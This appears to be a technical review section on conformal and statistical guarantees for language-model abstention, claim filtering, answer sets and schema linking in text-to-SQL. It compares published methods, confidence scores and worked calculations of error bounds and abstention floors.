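*COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), applies upper bounds to language models that answer or abstain. It bounds the error rate among answers with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming independent questions from one source. Its formula includes the stopping rule, since a threshold qualifies only if every stricter one does too. Applied literally, the formula would usually reject every threshold because, unless scores are tied, the strictest one allows only one answer, and at δ = 0.05 even a correct answer gives an upper bound of 95%. The paper's practical instructions are instead to take the largest uncertainty threshold that passes, without requiring the stricter ones to pass.

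Dong and Shinnou's algorithm also doesn't match their theorem. The theorem requires a fixed list of thresholds and divides δ by its length. The algorithm uses the whole of δ, tries every calibration score as a threshold, and keeps the most lenient one that passes. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, but the published loop continues after a failure, so neither the theorem's proof nor the proof for fixed-sequence testing covers it. Both papers appeal to the fact that the error rate usually changes steadily with the threshold, but that doesn't fix the problem. In the example with the useless score, the error rate is the same at every threshold, and an unrestricted search still violates the guarantee.

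The fix is easy, and the measured error rates are mostly good. Wang and colleagues tested five models on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The error rate among the answers given, averaged over 100 random splits, stayed below the target. At a 15% target on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of its right answers, 36 percentage points more than with an earlier method, conformal alignment. At 19% it kept all of them, but it already met that target without abstaining, since it got only about 16.5% of questions wrong.

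In one comparison, with Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA and a 25% target error rate, Hoeffding's bound kept 92% of the right answers and the exact bound only 79%. The exact bound should keep at least as many, since it is never looser than Hoeffding's at the same δ. It scored lower because the scoring records zero for any split where the measured error rate exceeds the target. The exact bound lets the system's error rate get closer to the target, so the measured rate exceeds it more often. The 13-point gap implies that this happened on at least about 13 of the 100 splits, although δ was 5%. This does not show that the guarantee failed, because when the calibration and test halves are the same size, random variation in the test half would put the measured rate above the target on about 12% of splits even with a valid bound.

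#### Methods that bound something else

*FactTest*, by Nie, Hou and colleagues (2025), bounds, with high probability, the share of a model's hallucinations that the system mistakes for truthful answers and lets through. If a model would get 500 of 1,000 questions wrong and the limit is 5%, at most 25 wrong answers reach users. If 25 wrong answers get through along with 225 right ones, 10% of the answers given are wrong, but if only 25 right ones get through, half are wrong. The guarantee keeps wrong answers to at most 2.5% of all questions in this example, but it does not bound the error rate among the answers given. Nie and colleagues report that abstention improved accuracy by more than 40% on question-answering benchmarks.

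Xu, Chen and colleagues do target the error rate among answers, but their user sets the answer rate. The method picks the threshold that yields this rate and then calculates a lower bound on the share of answers that are right:

(1 − β)/(answer rate + 1/(*n* + 1)) × *c*/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of calibration questions, *c* is the number the model gets right, and 1 − β is approximately the share of those right answers that the threshold keeps. The formula treats the observed accuracy, *c*/*n*, as the model's true accuracy and has no δ, so its result stays very close to the observed error rate. If the system answers 200 of 399 calibration questions with 6 mistakes, and would get 300 right if it answered them all, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the error rate among answers. The exact binomial bound at δ = 0.10 is 5.2%. The 3.6% is better read as an estimate of average performance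 than as a limit for the threshold in use.

The method's main contribution is a better confidence score, built from how a model's internal representations change between layers. Averaged over six datasets, 25% of the answers given were wrong, the lowest error rate among the scores compared. However, the method does not let a user specify a target error rate, such as 5%.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines abstention with prediction sets. It uses one threshold to choose which inputs to accept and another to set how many candidate labels to return for them. For a given group of accepted inputs, enlarging the prediction sets never increases the loss, which restores the property that conformal risk control needs. A system that returns a single answer has no set to enlarge, so it can't use this approach directly.

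Selective conformal risk control (SCRC) has two versions. SCRC-T recalculates the acceptance threshold for each new input, using that input's own confidence score along with the calibration scores. This treats the new input exactly like the calibration inputs, so the accepted inputs remain exchangeable and the bound holds on average. SCRC-I sets both thresholds once and gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ when inputs are independent. It gets this bound by dividing an upper bound on the loss counted over all inputs by a lower bound on the share accepted.

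The experiments used photographs and retinal scans, not language. On CIFAR-10, SCRC-I had a reported loss of 9.6%, with a 10% target, 70% of images accepted and δ = 0.10. With the 10,000 calibration images available, the safety margins in the published formula would have held the observed loss to about 8% or less, so the experiment seems to have used a weaker correction than the one in the proof. The paper acknowledges that a further step, which searches for smaller prediction sets, is also outside the main guarantee.

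Dividing one bound by another gives a loose result when a system answers rarely. If the margin on the overall loss is two percentage points and the system answers 10% of questions, the margin on the error rate among answers is about 20 points. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, avoid the division. For a 10% target, their method scores each wrong answer 0.9, each right answer −0.1 and each abstention 0. The average score is at or below zero exactly when at most 10% of answers are wrong, so bounding that average is enough. They add a lower bound on the answer rate, which stops a system from meeting its target by answering almost nothing.

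The table compares the five methods' stated guarantees.

| Method | What it bounds | Type of promise | Assumption | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactTest, Nie and colleagues | Share of would-be wrong answers that get through | High probability | Independent questions from one source, with an extension for some changes in the questions | Question answering |
| COIN, Wang and colleagues | Error rate among answers | Probability at least 1 − δ | Independent questions from one source | Question answering, with and without images |
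| SCRC-T, Xu, Guo and Wei | Loss of prediction sets on accepted inputs | Average | Exchangeable inputs | Image classification |
| SCRC-I, Xu, Guo and Wei | Loss of prediction sets on accepted inputs | Probability at least 1 − δ | Independent inputs from one source | Image classification |
| Geometry-calibrated abstention, Xu, Chen and colleagues | Share of answers that are right, at a chosen answer rate | Average, using estimated accuracy | Exchangeable questions | Question answering and reasoning |
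| Confidence-interval calibration, Dong and Shinnou | Error rate among answers | Probability at least 1 − δ | Exchangeable questions in the theorem, independent ones in its proof | Question answering |

#### What a certificate is worth when few thresholds pass

A failure probability δ of 10% is the chance that a calibration set produces a certificate for an unsafe threshold, counted over all calibration sets, including those that produce no certificate. The share of certified thresholds that are unsafe can therefore be higher than 10%. If no threshold is safe for a given model and target, every certified threshold is unsafe, however small δ is.

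Some of Dong and Shinnou's results come close to this. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, using a 5% target and the exact bound, 86 of 100 splits produced no acceptable threshold. On the other 14, the system answered about 4% of questions, and its error rate on those averaged 5.5%, above the target. With the smaller Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA, one split in 100 produced a threshold, and its error rate was 5.7%. If a developer keeps drawing new calibration sets until one passes, δ therefore no longer bounds the probability that the resulting threshold's true error rate exceeds the target.

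## Confidence scores and how many questions go unanswered

The guarantees described so far hold for any confidence score, even one drawn at random, but a poor score leaves more questions unanswered. If the score is useless, a model whose base risk exceeds the target has to abstain on every question.

The one condition is that the score must not depend on the calibration questions. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) states this for scores that combine several signals, which must be fitted on separate data. Choosing between scores raises the same problem. An owner who tries six scores on one calibration set and keeps the one that lets the model answer the most questions has searched for a threshold six times. The owner needs either separate questions for choosing the score or a Bonferroni correction.

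### The least a system can abstain

When the base risk μ is above the target α, some questions must go unanswered even with a perfect confidence score. Kotte derives the minimum by counting. Let *p* be the answer rate.

1. If the model answered everything, a share μ of all questions would get a wrong answer. The system either gives each of these wrong answers or withholds it.
2. If the system meets its target, at most a share α of its answers are wrong. These make up at most α*p* of all questions.
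3. The withheld wrong answers make up at most 1 − *p* of all questions, and reach that limit only if every withheld answer is wrong.

Therefore μ ≤ α*p* + (1 − *p*), which rearranges to

abstention rate = 1 − *p* ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte applies this to CoNLL, a set of news articles in which models must find the names of people, places and organisations. The largest model tested, with 72 billion parameters, had a base risk of 0.24. To meet a 10% target, it must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family had a base risk of 0.42 and must abstain on at least 0.32/0.90, or 35.6%. More calibration data or a tighter bound can't lower these minimums.

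This floor applies when the target is the error rate among answered questions. When the target is the overall error rate, the floor is μ − α, or 14% and 32% for the same two models, because withholding a wrong answer removes one error without changing the total number of questions.

### Abstention above the floor

Real systems abstain more than the floor requires. In the racing database example, the system got 50 of the 199 calibration questions wrong, and the owner wanted at most 20% of answers to be wrong. A perfect confidence score would meet that target by withholding 13 answers. The score actually used, agreement among ten attempts, first brings the observed error rate below 20% at a threshold of 6, which withholds 39 answers. The upper bound on the error rate must also meet the target, which raises the threshold to 8 and withholds 71. Of those 71 abstentions, 13 were unavoidable, 26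 came from imperfect ranking, and 32 came from the safety margin for a small calibration set.

Kotte's own decomposition leaves out the safety margin and divides the rest of the excess into two gaps. The *dispersion gap* depends on how the losses are spread across answers. It is always zero when answers are labelled either right or wrong, so it matters only when answers can be partly wrong. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 and the target is 0.25. If half the answers are entirely wrong and the others entirely right, a perfect confidence score meets the target by withholding a third of all answers, which is the floor. If the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect score has to withhold half, because few of the answers it removes are completely wrong.

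The *ordering gap* depends on how well the score ranks the answers. If a share *g* of the withheld answers would have been wrong, the same count as before gives a required abstention rate of (μ − α)/(*g* − α), which equals the floor when *g* is 1.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, measured the share of withheld answers that were wrong for three open-source models on three sets of factual questions. The share averaged 59% when they withheld answers by log-probability and 85% when they used semantic entropy, a score based on repeated sampling. At those shares, a model with a base risk of 0.42 and a 10% target would have to abstain on 65% and 43% of questions, respectively, compared with 36% if every withheld answer were wrong. These figures are only illustrative, because the share changes with the number of answers withheld.

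The same study tested TruthRL, a method that trains the model to decide when to abstain. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, which was no better than the share for semantic entropy. TruthRL still made fewer errors at the same answer rate, but only because the training had also improved its answers.

When confidence scores don't reliably rank correct queries above wrong ones, abstention can do more harm than the errors it prevents. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, added a rejection rule based on token probabilities to a GPT-based system that wrote correct queries for 77% of questions. The rule rejected 98% of the wrong queries, but also so many correct ones that only 19% of questions still got a correct query.

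### How often certification succeeds

Kotte tested how often a guarantee on the error rate among answers is attainable. The study covered six open-weight models, eight datasets and six confidence scores, which gave 179 usable combinations. Testing each combination with targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% made 716 settings. In each, Kotte searched for a threshold by fixed-sequence testing with δ = 0.10 and compared three upper bounds.

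The *empirical Bernstein bound*, unlike Hoeffding's, uses the variation observed in the sample. This makes it tighter when nearly all answers are right, but the bound also includes a fixed penalty that loosens it in small samples. The third method, which Kotte calls *e-CRC*, treats the test as a series of bets that the error rate is below the target. It starts with a stake of 1, which grows with each right answer and shrinks with each wrong one. If the true error rate is at or above the target, the stake does not grow on average and has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so the method certifies the threshold if the stake reaches 10.

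The second column of the table, calculated from Kotte's formulas, shows how many answers each method needs, with no mistakes among them, to certify a 10% target.

| Method | Flawless answers needed | Settings certified, of 716 | JSON extraction, of 88 | Other tasks, of 628 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 51 | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 71 | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| e-CRC | 49 | 80 | 72 | 8 |

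None of the certified thresholds exceeded its target on the test questions. The exact binomial bound would need only 22 answers, all correct, but it only works when every answer is marked right or wrong, and some of Kotte's tasks give partial credit. A tighter general method, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, certified 94 settings. Kotte left it out of the main comparison because it had slightly more violations on test data, though far fewer than δ allows.

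The choice of bound mattered much less than the task. Nearly all the successes came from JSON extraction, where models copy fields from a document into a fixed format and the average base risk was 3%. On the other seven datasets, the average base risk ranged from 33% to 80%, far above any of the original targets. When the target was raised to 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the combinations for finding names, 19% for multiple-choice questions and 13% for factual questions. At that target, Hoeffding certified more combinations than empirical Bernstein, 57 of 179 against 48, because the losses varied too much for Bernstein's adjustment to offset its penalty.

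These counts are for models from 2024 and 2025, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Stronger models would have lower base risks and more certifiable settings. The JSON documents also came from templates, which probably made the task easier than extraction from real documents.

### Four kinds of confidence score

Researchers usually compare scores by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC and the ways a threshold can divide the answers both depend only on the order of the scores. An overconfident score can therefore be as useful for abstention as a well-calibrated one if it ranks the answers equally well.

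The confidence score that takes the least computation uses the probability the model assigned to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, as it wrote the answer. The score can be the product of these probabilities, which penalises long answers, or their average, which can hide one low-probability token among many high-probability ones. In a database query, many tokens don't affect whether the query is right.

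In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026) ignored spaces and optional keywords, and added together the probabilities of equivalent forms such as `SELECT` and `select`. With four older models on BIRD, this raised the AUROC of the average from 0.74–0.77 to 0.78–0.83. Such scores require token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer.

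A confidence score based on agreement among repeated answers needs only the model's output. For SQL, two queries can count as matching if they have identical text, the same structure or the same result when run on the database.

*Semantic entropy* also uses repeated answers, but measures how much their meanings vary. The system groups answers with the same meaning and calculates −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The result is zero when all the answers agree and highest when every answer differs in meaning. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that without the grouping, different wordings of one answer would count as disagreement.

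Entropy doesn't depend on which answer the user will see. If four of five queries return the same result, the entropy is the same whether the system shows one of those four or the fifth. Agreement with the shown query, however, is 80% if the system shows one of the four and 20% if it shows the fifth. Venkat and Anjali (2026) prove this in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, but they also find that the two scores ranked real answers almost equally well when both scores used the same rule for matching results. Kotte reports a much larger difference on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.82 for agreement and 0.52 for semantic entropy, but attributes the low figure to grouping answers by exact match, so this comparison is not a fair test of semantic entropy.

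The fourth kind of score comes from a *verifier*, a model that reads the question, the schema and the proposed query and judges whether the query is right. The score is either the probability the verifier gives to the word "yes" or a number it writes from 0 to 100. Self-reported confidence, where a model rates its own query while writing it, works much less well. In tests by Entezari Maleki and colleagues, it had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.63 on BIRD.

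### Ranking right and wrong database queries

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared these scores on 800 BIRD questions about eight databases. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote eight queries for each question, and Richardson scored the most frequent one. That query returned the same result as the reference query on 45% of questions, so the base risk was 55%.

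| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement on the result | 0.61 |
| Agreement on the query's structure | 0.62 |
| Average log-probability | 0.67 |
| Agreement on the query's text | 0.68 |
| Verifier: GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 |
| Verifier: GPT-4o | 0.77 |
| Verifier: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.82 |

Scoring queries by whether they ran and returned rows was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. The two larger verifiers worked well together because they made different mistakes; the correlation between their scores was only 0.43.

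The generator struggled mostly with calculation. Only 28% of queries that needed arithmetic were right, while accuracy hardly changed with the number of tables a query had to join. A verifier can check whether a formula fits the question, whereas agreement only shows whether the model keeps choosing the same formula. Agreement was least informative on the simpler questions, where the model often gave the same wrong answer every time.

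Richardson also trained verifiers on 6,400 labelled queries. The verifiers reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, about the same as the large general-purpose models, but did worse on new databases.

Other studies rank the scores differently. Entezari Maleki and colleagues tested an adjusted token probability on BIRD, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83, as high as Richardson's pair of verifiers. Agreement on results reached 0.76 in their tests and 0.61 in Richardson's. Venkat and Anjali, using the newer GPT-5.1 on Spider, found an AUROC of 0.75 for agreement alone and 0.84 when they averaged it with a verifier's score. The verifier alone had mixed results, and a separate checker already built into their system did worse than agreement in every test.

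These studies differ in their questions, prompts and ways of deciding which queries are right. The last difference alone can change the result, since Liu and colleagues found that the labels used to build and judge a score can shift its AUROC by several points. An owner should therefore compare scores on their own system and database rather than rely on a benchmark's ranking.

#### From ranking to answer rates

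Richardson then chose thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The next table shows the results for a score that combines all the signals. The second column gives the highest answer rate that the floor allows, calculated from the base risk.

| Target for error rate among answers | Highest possible answer rate | Actual answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
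| 20% | 56% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 64% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 75% | 58% | 38% |

With agreement on the query's text as the score, no threshold met any of the three targets.

These thresholds carry no guarantee, because Richardson required only the observed error rate on the calibration half to meet the target. Adding a formal guarantee with δ = 0.10 and a Bonferroni correction left no acceptable threshold for error targets of 20% or 30%. At a 40% target, the system could answer only 16% of questions instead of 58%.

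A short calculation reproduces the shortfall. At the 30% target, answering 27% of 400 questions gives 108 answers. If 26 of them (24%) are wrong, the exact upper bound on the error rate is about 30%, before any correction for trying several thresholds.

Richardson concludes that a better certificate would probably need a stronger generator or more calibration data, not a different score. More data would help at the 40% target, where the safety margin removed most of the answers. But at the 20% target, the system answered only 9% of questions even without a margin, while a perfect score would have let it answer 56%, so the score's poor ranking of answers was the main obstacle there.

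### Confident mistakes

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a strict target is attainable, because AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while a strict target depends on the few answers with the highest scores. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions. For Qwen3 4B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA. Yet many answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of almost exactly zero, because the model had given the same answer every time.

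A threshold cannot separate answers with identical scores, so the error rate within that group limits how far the system can reduce its errors, as it did with Gemini Pro's match count on TriviaQA. Phillips and colleagues found such a limit with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where entropy-based scores could bring the error rate below 15% only if the system answered almost nothing. When they set thresholds for stricter targets without a safety margin, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. A valid conformal procedure would usually have made the system abstain instead.

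The problem is worse on questions that models tend to answer confidently but wrongly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Models have learned the misconceptions from their training text, so repeated sampling produces the same wrong answer.

Phillips and colleagues improved the ranking by adding a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer would be right. The classifier gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy. The combined score generally let the models answer more questions at a given error rate and kept the error rate closer to its target. It did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets on the hardest medical questions, where the models were often wrong and the classifier was less dependable. The classifier also needs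 labelled answers separate from the calibration set. All four models were small, and the researchers caution that larger ones may fail differently.

### What a lower base risk changes

Text-to-SQL systems are now much more accurate than the models used in most of these experiments. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported an execution accuracy on BIRD of 80% for Google's system, 73% for GPT-5.5 and 71% for Claude Opus 4.6. At a base risk of 20%, the floor for a 10% target is 11%, compared with 50% for Richardson's generator. The floor for a 20% target is zero.

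The errors that a better model still makes may be harder to detect. Richardson found that GPT-4o-mini was less effective at verifying a stronger generator, GPT-4.1-mini, with an AUROC of 0.68 instead of 0.72. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy lowered its error rate at the same answer rate in 81 of 90 comparisons, but often made the model's own confidence signals less informative. A separate classifier kept most of its ability to pick out wrong answers, but only after they refitted it to the new model. A developer who upgrades the generator therefore has to recheck the confidence score as well as recalibrate the threshold.

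Venkat and Anjali's results on Spider show what abstention can add to an already accurate system. GPT-5.1 got 7.4% of questions wrong before any abstention, as judged by another model. Their rule showed an answer without a warning only if at least four of five attempts agreed and no automatic check had failed. Of these answers, 4.3% were wrong, and the system withheld 8.8% of the right answers altogether. A 10% error target would have required no abstention, and a 5% target would have required leaving at least 2.5% of questions unanswered.

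Certifying the 5% target would still take a large calibration set, because an observed error rate of 4.3% is so close to it. With δ = 0.10 and the exact binomial bound, it would take about 1,700 answered questions, and Spider's whole development set has only 1,034.

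## Returning a shorter answer or a set of answers instead of abstaining

Abstention discards a whole answer even when most of it is right. If a biography contains nine true statements and one with a wrong date, the methods described so far can only show all ten statements or none. A system could instead remove the doubtful statements, or offer the user several candidate answers, at least one of which should be right. Conformal calibration can set the rule for which statements to remove or which candidates to offer.

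### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, aim for answers that contain no false claim with probability at least 1 − α. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims, and people label each claim true or false.
2. Every claim gets a confidence score.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim. An answer with no false claims gets a value below every score.
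4. Sort the recorded values from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above the cut-off, and have the model merge them into a text.

With 199 calibration answers and α = 0.10, the cut-off is the 180th lowest value. If there are no ties, 19 of the calibration answers still contain a false claim after filtering, the same number of mistakes the abstention rule allows. A new answer then has at most a 10% chance of keeping a false claim, by the argument from ranks. This bound applies to the list of claims, and to the final text only if the merging step neither adds nor drops any claims.

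Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, now several generations old, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves, counting subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as false. The best practical way to score a claim was to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contained it.

On biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%, while keeping about half of the claims. On questions typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share from 78% to 93%. On competition mathematics, removing about a tenth raised it from 75% to about 90%. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of *i* and got one of them wrong. The filter removed that step and the incorrect total, so the user had to finish the sum.

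The measured rates were close to the targets when averaged over 1,000 random splits into 25 calibration and 25 test questions. Random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable, so this agreement confirms that the procedure works as designed but doesn't show how it would perform on questions from another source. The measured rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across individual splits.

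### Guarantees that adapt to the question

With a single cut-off for all questions, the average can hide large differences between topics. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered GPT-3.5's biographies of people with Wikipedia pages and found Mohri and Hashimoto's method much less reliable for obscure people than for famous ones.

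Their alternative lets the cut-off vary with features of the question, using *quantile regression* to estimate how a chosen percentile of the calibration values changes with those features. If the features indicate which groups a question belongs to, such as medical topics, the promised error rate holds within each group, averaged over calibration sets. Compared with a fixed cut-off, this removes more claims from biographies of obscure people and fewer from those of famous people. Nobody can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data.

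Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability vary between answers. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5 gave a short paragraph. Guaranteeing with 90% probability that the answer contained no unsupported claim required removing nearly all of it. Their method instead kept almost the entire paragraph and gave a probability of 63%. Across the medical questions, they chose each probability so that about 70% of the claims would be kept, which gave values between 50% and 85%. The method guarantees that these probabilities are accurate. For example, of the answers given a probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no unsupported claim. However, a patient who wants 90% certainty still doesn't get a usable answer about the vaccine.

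A better confidence score keeps more claims under the same guarantee. Training a weighted combination of four confidence scores to keep as many claims as possible raised the share kept under a 90% guarantee from 24% to 39%.

### Claims that depend on one another

Removing claims one at a time can break an argument. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, in which "*p*² is even" is justified only if the earlier step "*p*² = 2*q*²" is still there.

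Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore require every remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted facts and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which other claims each one relies on. The filter first removes claims that are too risky, then any claim that relies on a removed one. Calibration works as before, except that it records for each answer the risk level at which the remaining argument first contains an error.

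On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered arguments were sound, and they kept close to 80% of the original claims. At that target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer. The rest were sound but didn't solve the problem. GPT-4 had an error rate of 11% when it completed the filtered arguments, compared with 28% when it answered from scratch and 17% when it completed arguments filtered claim by claim. The guarantee doesn't cover these completions, because the model can make new mistakes in them. The approach also needs text with a logical order. For biographies, the graphs were meaningless and some contained loops.

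*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes doubtful claims less specific instead of deleting them. For example, "the race took place on 14 May 1978" could become "the race took place in the 1970s", which is true for many more possible dates. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof already allows this, since it requires only a series of increasingly cautious versions of an answer, ending with an empty one. In tests on two sets of factual questions, vaguer answers were correct more often, as expected. The researchers also trained a model to make these changes in wording itself.

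### Nearly empty answers and mismatched calibration

An answer with every claim removed contains no errors, so it satisfies the guarantee. The overall error rate has the same weakness under abstention. If 10% of all filtered answers contain a false claim and 40% are empty, then one in six of the non-empty answers contains a false claim.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, 2026) propose reporting the share of answers that are not empty and the share of those that are free of errors. A true but irrelevant sentence would pass both measures, so they also check whether the text left after filtering has enough correct information to answer the question. They tested filtering on biographies, mathematics and search questions, with reference texts supplied to the models. At strict targets, many answers came out empty or nearly so. Larger scoring models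 did not reliably help, and a small model trained to check whether a text supports a claim matched or outperformed language models that needed over 100 times as much computation.

*CARE* (2026), a method for medical summaries, limits omissions as well as hallucinations. An empty summary has no hallucinations but omits everything, so it exceeds the omission limit. The hallucination limit uses the same "plus one" rule as abstention. The omission limit depends on two settings, so the method searches for them with fixed-sequence testing.

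Robustness tests by Chen, Chen and their colleagues also show how much the filter depends on calibration data that match the answers being filtered. When they set the cut-off with Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 examples and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most severely in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration set at a high enough rate brought the share back to the target, but many more answers were then empty, because the scores did not separate the planted claims from true ones and the filter had to be stricter.

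### Offering several candidates

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, return a set of whole answers, calibrated to contain at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability. The system samples answers one at a time, rejects any that are low-quality or too similar to one already in the set, and stops when its confidence in the set as a whole is high enough. It uses the calibration questions to set how strict each rule is.

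A set of sampled answers can't include an answer the model never produces. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* that, with such sets alone, coverage can't be guaranteed above the share of questions for which the model finds a right answer within its allowed number of attempts. They add a label, "Everything Else", that stands for all the answers not yet sampled. If the model finds a right answer for 70% of questions and the user wants 90% coverage, at least 20% of the sets must include this label. For those questions the system is in effect abstaining, although it may still list candidates.

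Noorani and colleagues draw more samples for questions where another is likely to help, so as to use the label as rarely as possible. They estimate whether another sample will help from how often each answer has appeared so far. Further sampling is likely to reveal new answers if many have appeared only once, but to add little if the same answer has appeared ten times.

For database queries, a set is useful when a question has more than one valid reading. Vaidya, Sankararaman and colleagues (2025), in *ODIN*, give the example of a request for average salaries by department from a database with both a current department table and one from 2022. Repeated sampling tends to produce the same query in different wording, so ODIN hides a table or column that an earlier query used and asks the model to try again. A conformal threshold then discards unlikely queries, and the user picks from the rest.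 On a benchmark of ambiguous questions, ODIN's sets contained the right query 1.5 to 2 times as often as those of other methods, and were less than half the size. The conformal guarantee limits how often ODIN discards a right query, but not how often it fails to generate one.

### A guaranteed set of tables

Schema linking is better suited to sets because the candidates are known in advance. A database has a fixed list of tables, and if the linker passes all of them to the model that writes the SQL, it can't leave out one that the question needs. The linker can therefore meet the guarantee for any target without abstaining.

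Suppose a model gives each table a relevance score between 0 and 1 for the question, and the system passes on every table whose score reaches a threshold. The loss is 1 if any needed table is missing and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold can only add tables, so it never increases the loss, and conformal risk control applies. The rule chooses the highest threshold for which

(questions with a missing table + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

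With 199 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the left-hand side is at most 10/200 if no more than 9 questions miss a table.

The threshold is based on the lowest score among the needed tables for each calibration question. A question misses a needed table exactly when this lowest score is below the threshold. There are 199 of these scores, one per question, and the threshold is the tenth smallest, so at most nine questions fall below it. By the argument from ranks, a new question exchangeable with the calibration questions has at most a 5% chance of missing a needed table.

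The racing database shows why the threshold may have to be low. The question "Which drivers raced in 2009?" clearly involves `drivers` and `races`, but the query also needs `lapTimes`, the only table that connects them. The question doesn't mention lap times, so a model that compares wording might score the three tables at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.24. If the tenth lowest score in the calibration set is also 0.24, every question will get all the tables that score 0.24 or higher, including many it doesn't need.

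### What the extra tables cost

A missing table usually does more harm than an extra one. *AttnLink* (2026) notes that the SQL writer can rarely recover a table once the linking step has removed it, whereas a few irrelevant tables usually add only redundant text. But Richardson (2026) notes in *Calibrated Bayesian Selection of Schema Subgraphs for Database Question Answering* that passing the whole schema wastes prompt space and makes the answer worse, because irrelevant material distracts the model.

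The system Richardson describes selects tables much as the threshold rule above does. It calculates a probability for every combination of tables from the wording of the question and the links between tables. Each selected table that is linked to another table adds a fixed amount, β, to that table's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the question needs it. A table with a probability of 0.24 has log-odds of −1.15, so two selected linked tables raise its probability above 0.5 if β is greater than about 0.58. In the racing example, `drivers` and `races` would raise the probability of `lapTimes` in this way.

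With a fixed budget of four tables, the links raised the share of BIRD questions that received every needed table from 81% to 86%. When the system chose how many tables to pass, as it does with a calibrated threshold, the links gave no advantage over a simpler method that also used the number of tables questions usually need.

Richardson also measured the average number of tables the system must pass for a given share of questions to receive every table they need. The tests used only questions that need at least two tables, and counted the tables in one reference query per question as the needed ones.

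| Share of questions with every needed table | Tables passed, BIRD | Tables passed, Spider |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 97.5% | 6.0 | 3.5 |

On BIRD, halving the share of questions with a missing table requires passing almost one more table per question. The typical question needs two tables and the databases average 7.4, so at the strictest target the system passes most of the schema.

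These figures come with no formal guarantee. When Richardson added split conformal calibration with a 90% target, the system never missed a needed table on BIRD, but it passed an average of 7.4 tables, practically the whole schema. Richardson attributes this to the hardest questions, for which the needed tables rank last, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a 90% target allows the rule to fail on the hardest tenth of questions. The most likely cause is that many calibration questions shared the same cut-off value, so the rule had no intermediate level to choose. Without these ties, split conformal prediction would have missed a table on nearly 10% of questions. A finer score might bring the average much closer to the 4.3 tables in the first row.

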